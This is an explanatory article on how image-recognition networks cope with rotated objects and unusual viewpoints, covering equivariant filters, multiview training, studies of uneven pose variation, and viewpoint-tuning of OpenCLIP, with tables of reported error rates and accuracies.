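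A picture of nine pixels is enough to show how this works. Here it is before and after a quarter turn clockwise:

```
1 1 1        0 1 1
1 0 0        0 0 1
0 0 0        0 0 1
```

If a filter adds up the top row, its three rotated copies add up the right column, the bottom row and the left column.

| Copy of the filter | Before the turn | After the turn |
|---|---|---|
| Top row | 3 | 2 |
| Right column | 1 | 3 |
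| Bottom row | 0 | 1 |
| Left column | 2 | 0 |

After the turn, the same four numbers appear one place further down, with the last moved to the top. This is equivariance, and the shift is the rule *T*′ᵣ. The largest number is 3 both times, so a network that keeps only the largest is invariant.

A full network does this in every layer, keeping its features in groups of four. The last step depends on the task, as *Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology* (2018) explains for microscope images of tissue. A network that names what is in a picture combines the four numbers into one, so that the answer doesn't depend on the rotation. A network that outlines something in the picture has to produce an outline that turns with the picture.

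Cohen and Welling tested their equivariant network on handwritten digits rotated to random angles. It misclassified 2.28% of them, compared with 5.03% for an ordinary network with about the same number of parameters. A version that kept only the largest value across rotations after every layer misclassified 3.21%. Discarding the rotation that early prevents later layers from detecting whether the parts of a digit are turned correctly relative to one another.

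The design also helped on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in which objects are mostly upright. A version that also accounted for mirror images lowered one network's error from 9.45% to 6.46%. When both networks also trained on flipped and slightly shifted pictures, the difference shrank from 3 percentage points to 0.7, so augmentation provides some of the same benefit. Neither test measured how well such a network recognizes household objects photographed in unusual poses.

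The guarantee is exact only for quarter turns. A network with four copies of each filter still has to learn from examples how to handle a picture tilted by 45 degrees. More copies would narrow the gaps between the angles, but pixels on a square grid don't line up after a 45-degree turn. Cohen and Welling suggested hexagonal grids, which have more symmetries.

### Why the guarantee stops at depth

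However many copies are used, the guarantee does not extend to an object turned in depth. Suppose a mug's handle is hidden behind it, and a cup has the same shape and colour but no handle. Separate photographs of the two from the same position are identical. If both are then given a quarter turn on the table, the mug's handle comes into view, while the cup looks the same.

One old picture has led to two different new ones, so no operation *T*ᵣ turns the old picture into the new one, and the equation for equivariance can't be written down. Choosing better features doesn't help. The network has to give both objects the same features in the old picture, so a fixed rule would predict the same new features for both. If that prediction were right for both, the network couldn't distinguish a mug with a visible handle from a cup without one.

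The filters in the nine-pixel example worked because a quarter turn only rearranges the pixels. Turning an object in depth replaces some of them with pixels from surfaces the first picture didn't show. A complete 3D scan avoids this problem because it contains every side, and Cohen and Welling planned to extend their method to rotations in three dimensions. But a robot's camera usually captures only one side of a chair.

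Networks can still learn what chairs tend to look like from below, as people do, but they need examples, which an equivariant design can't supply.

### Training on several sides of each object

In the drone experiments of Ho and colleagues, training on other objects from all eight angles greatly improved recognition of new views. This is some of the most direct evidence that multiview training helps. Part of the gain probably came from the networks getting used to green screens and blurred pictures, although networks without this training had already recognised the same objects from the front under those conditions.

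Photographing every kind of object from every side would be expensive, so it matters whether a network that has seen one car model only from the front and another only from the side can recognise the first from the side. Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) tested this kind of generalisation in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, using photographs of toy vehicles from the turntable collection of Borji and colleagues. Six kinds of vehicle and six viewing directions gave 36 combinations. They held back six combinations for testing, with each kind and each direction appearing in exactly one of them, and trained networks on some or all of the other 30.

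The number of training pictures stayed the same, so more combinations meant fewer pictures of each. Even so, networks trained on more combinations did substantially better on combinations they had never seen, though slightly worse on new pictures of the ones they had trained on. Rendered pictures of five car models gave the same pattern. The improvement also appeared when Madan and colleagues added the closest views first and increasingly distant ones later, so it didn't depend on the added views being close to the missing ones.

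The networks had to name both the vehicle and its direction. Using a separate network for each task worked much better on unseen combinations than using one network for both, even when the separate networks had far fewer artificial neurons, the units that calculate features. The researchers attribute this to specialised neurons, which respond to one kind of vehicle from any direction. They measured specialisation with two scores:

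selectivity = (*a* − *b*)/(*a* + *b*), and invariance = 1 − (highest − lowest).

Here *a* is the neuron's average activity for the vehicle it responds to most, and *b* is its average activity for the others. "Highest" and "lowest" refer to its activity for that vehicle across all directions, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose a neuron's activity for one car is 1.0, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7 from five directions, and averages 0.2 for other cars. Its selectivity is 0.6 and its invariance is 0.7. A second neuron's activity is 1.0, 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 0 for one car and averages 0.1 for the others. Its selectivity is also 0.6, but its invariance is 0 because it barely responds to the car from the last three directions. The overall score is the square root of selectivity times invariance, which is 0.65 for the first neuron and 0 for the second. As the networks trained on more combinations, both their scores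 and their accuracy on unseen combinations rose. This correlation doesn't prove that specialised neurons cause the improvement.

In Madan and colleagues' training sets, every vehicle and every direction appeared equally often, and all the vehicles were upright. Real photo collections are unbalanced, because a photographer can easily turn a mug upside down but not a bed.

### When only some classes turn

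In *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation*, Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues (2022) deliberately trained networks on a lopsided collection of images. They rendered 54 classes of object, with 50 3D models in each, and varied pose, size, position, background and the colour of the light. They took eleven pretrained networks, including CLIP, and trained them further on the renderings. The first column of the table shows how much accuracy the networks lost on new objects when they had trained only on the usual setting of each property. The second column shows the gap for half of the classes when the other half also appeared in unusual settings during training.

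| Property | No class varied in training | Half of the classes varied |
|---|---|---|
| Pose | 50 points | 60 points |
| Background | 22 points | 46 points |
| Size | 20 points | 48 points |
| Position | 6 points | 46 points |
| Colour of the light | 3 points | 50 points |

Pose caused by far the largest loss in the first column. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest this is because ordinary augmentation can imitate a new object position or lighting colour, while a new pose requires turning the object itself. CLIP did no better than average on pose, losing 51 points.

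The second column is more worrying, because training with some classes varied seems to have made the networks worse on the rest. The harm was noticeably smaller only for classes very similar to the varied ones. The two columns aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers describe the second as a difference between the varied and unvaried classes, so some of it may reflect improvement in the varied classes. But that can't explain much of the increase for position and light, where the networks could improve by only 3 to 6 points.

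A likely explanation is that the training set had created a new false clue. If only chairs and 26 other classes appear upside down in training, the network can learn that any upside-down object belongs to one of those 27 classes, and may then call an upside-down mug a chair. ObjectNet's random assignments were meant to break this kind of link between pose and class. Such a link would also explain why more combinations helped Madan and colleagues' networks. Each direction went with only three of the six kinds of vehicle when the networks trained on 18 of the 36 combinations, so the direction alone ruled out half of the answers, but it ruled out only one when they trained on 30.

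False clues can't be the whole explanation, because variation also did harm when it wasn't limited to certain classes. When a twentieth of all the objects appeared in varied positions, the loss from changing position rose from about 5 points to nearly 40. The networks may have memorised those few objects. The harm disappeared as more objects varied, and for some properties hardly any loss remained once half the objects did.

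Pose needed more variation in the training data than most other properties did. Even when every object appeared in unusual poses in half of its training pictures, a large gap remained. Robustness to pose also improved most when all five properties varied at once. A useful training set would therefore have to show nearly every class in many poses, and preferably in many rooms and at many sizes.

### Training on the worst viewpoints

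With so many possible views, it makes sense to concentrate on the ones a network handles worst. Engstrom and colleagues did this for tilted pictures by choosing the worst of ten. VIAT, a method that Ruan and colleagues published in 2023, does it for camera positions around a 3D object. If *R*(*v*) is the picture from viewpoint *v* and *L* measures how wrong the network's answer is, the aim is to find the network that gives

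min (average over objects of max *L*(*R*(*v*))),

where the maximum is over viewpoints and the minimum over the network's adjustable values. One step searches for viewpoints on which the network fails, the next trains it on them, and the two steps alternate. Ruan's team also built IM3D, a collection of objects seen from many viewpoints, to train on.

A year later, Ruan and colleagues applied a related idea to vision-language models. Their method, Omniview-Tuning, trains a model to give similar features to pictures of the same object from different sides. It adjusts only a small part of each model, about 4% of its parameters in the smallest case. They tested three versions of OpenCLIP, an open copy of CLIP trained on two billion web pictures. The test pictures came from ImageNet-V+, the set of objects rendered from viewpoints chosen to be hard.

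| Model | ImageNet-V+, before | ImageNet-V+, after | ImageNet, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 37.1% | 59.5% | 67.8% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 44.2% | 61.7% | 69.7% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 53.2% | 69.8% | 77.3% |

Accuracy on hard viewpoints rose by 17 to 22 points, while ordinary ImageNet accuracy stayed within about 2 points of its earlier level. This is a much better trade-off than random tilting gave Engstrom and colleagues' network, which lost 10 points. The gains also show that training on two billion web pictures had left a lot of room for improvement on such views.

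But ImageNet-V+ consists of synthetic objects, and the group that developed the training method also made the test. If the training pictures included similar renderings, some of the gain may come from training on images with the same rendered look. A model could improve by 20 points on rendered mugs seen from below and by much less on photographs of real mugs in kitchens.

### Which remedy works on which rotation

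| Remedy | Rotation on which it has worked | Pictures used in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Training on tilted pictures | In-plane, with the background turning too | ImageNet photographs, rendered objects |
| Equivariant filters | In-plane, with exact results only for quarter turns | Handwritten digits |
| Training on several sides | In depth, for upright objects turned like a plate on a turntable | Drone photographs, toy vehicles, rendered cars |
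| Omniview-Tuning | In depth, from viewpoints chosen to be hard | Rendered objects |

None of these results come from ObjectNet's pictures. The papers by Cohen and Welling and by Engstrom and colleagues predate ObjectNet. Madan and colleagues knew of it but wanted full control over which objects appeared from which side, and Ibrahim and colleagues made their own renderings for similar reasons. Taori and colleagues did use ObjectNet to test many networks trained on altered pictures and found little or no benefit, but the alterations were mostly things like noise and blur.

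ObjectNet records each object's rotation, so it could be used to test Omniview-Tuning on photographs from real rooms. One could run OpenCLIP on the overlap classes before and after tuning and see whether accuracy improves more on toppled objects than on upright ones.
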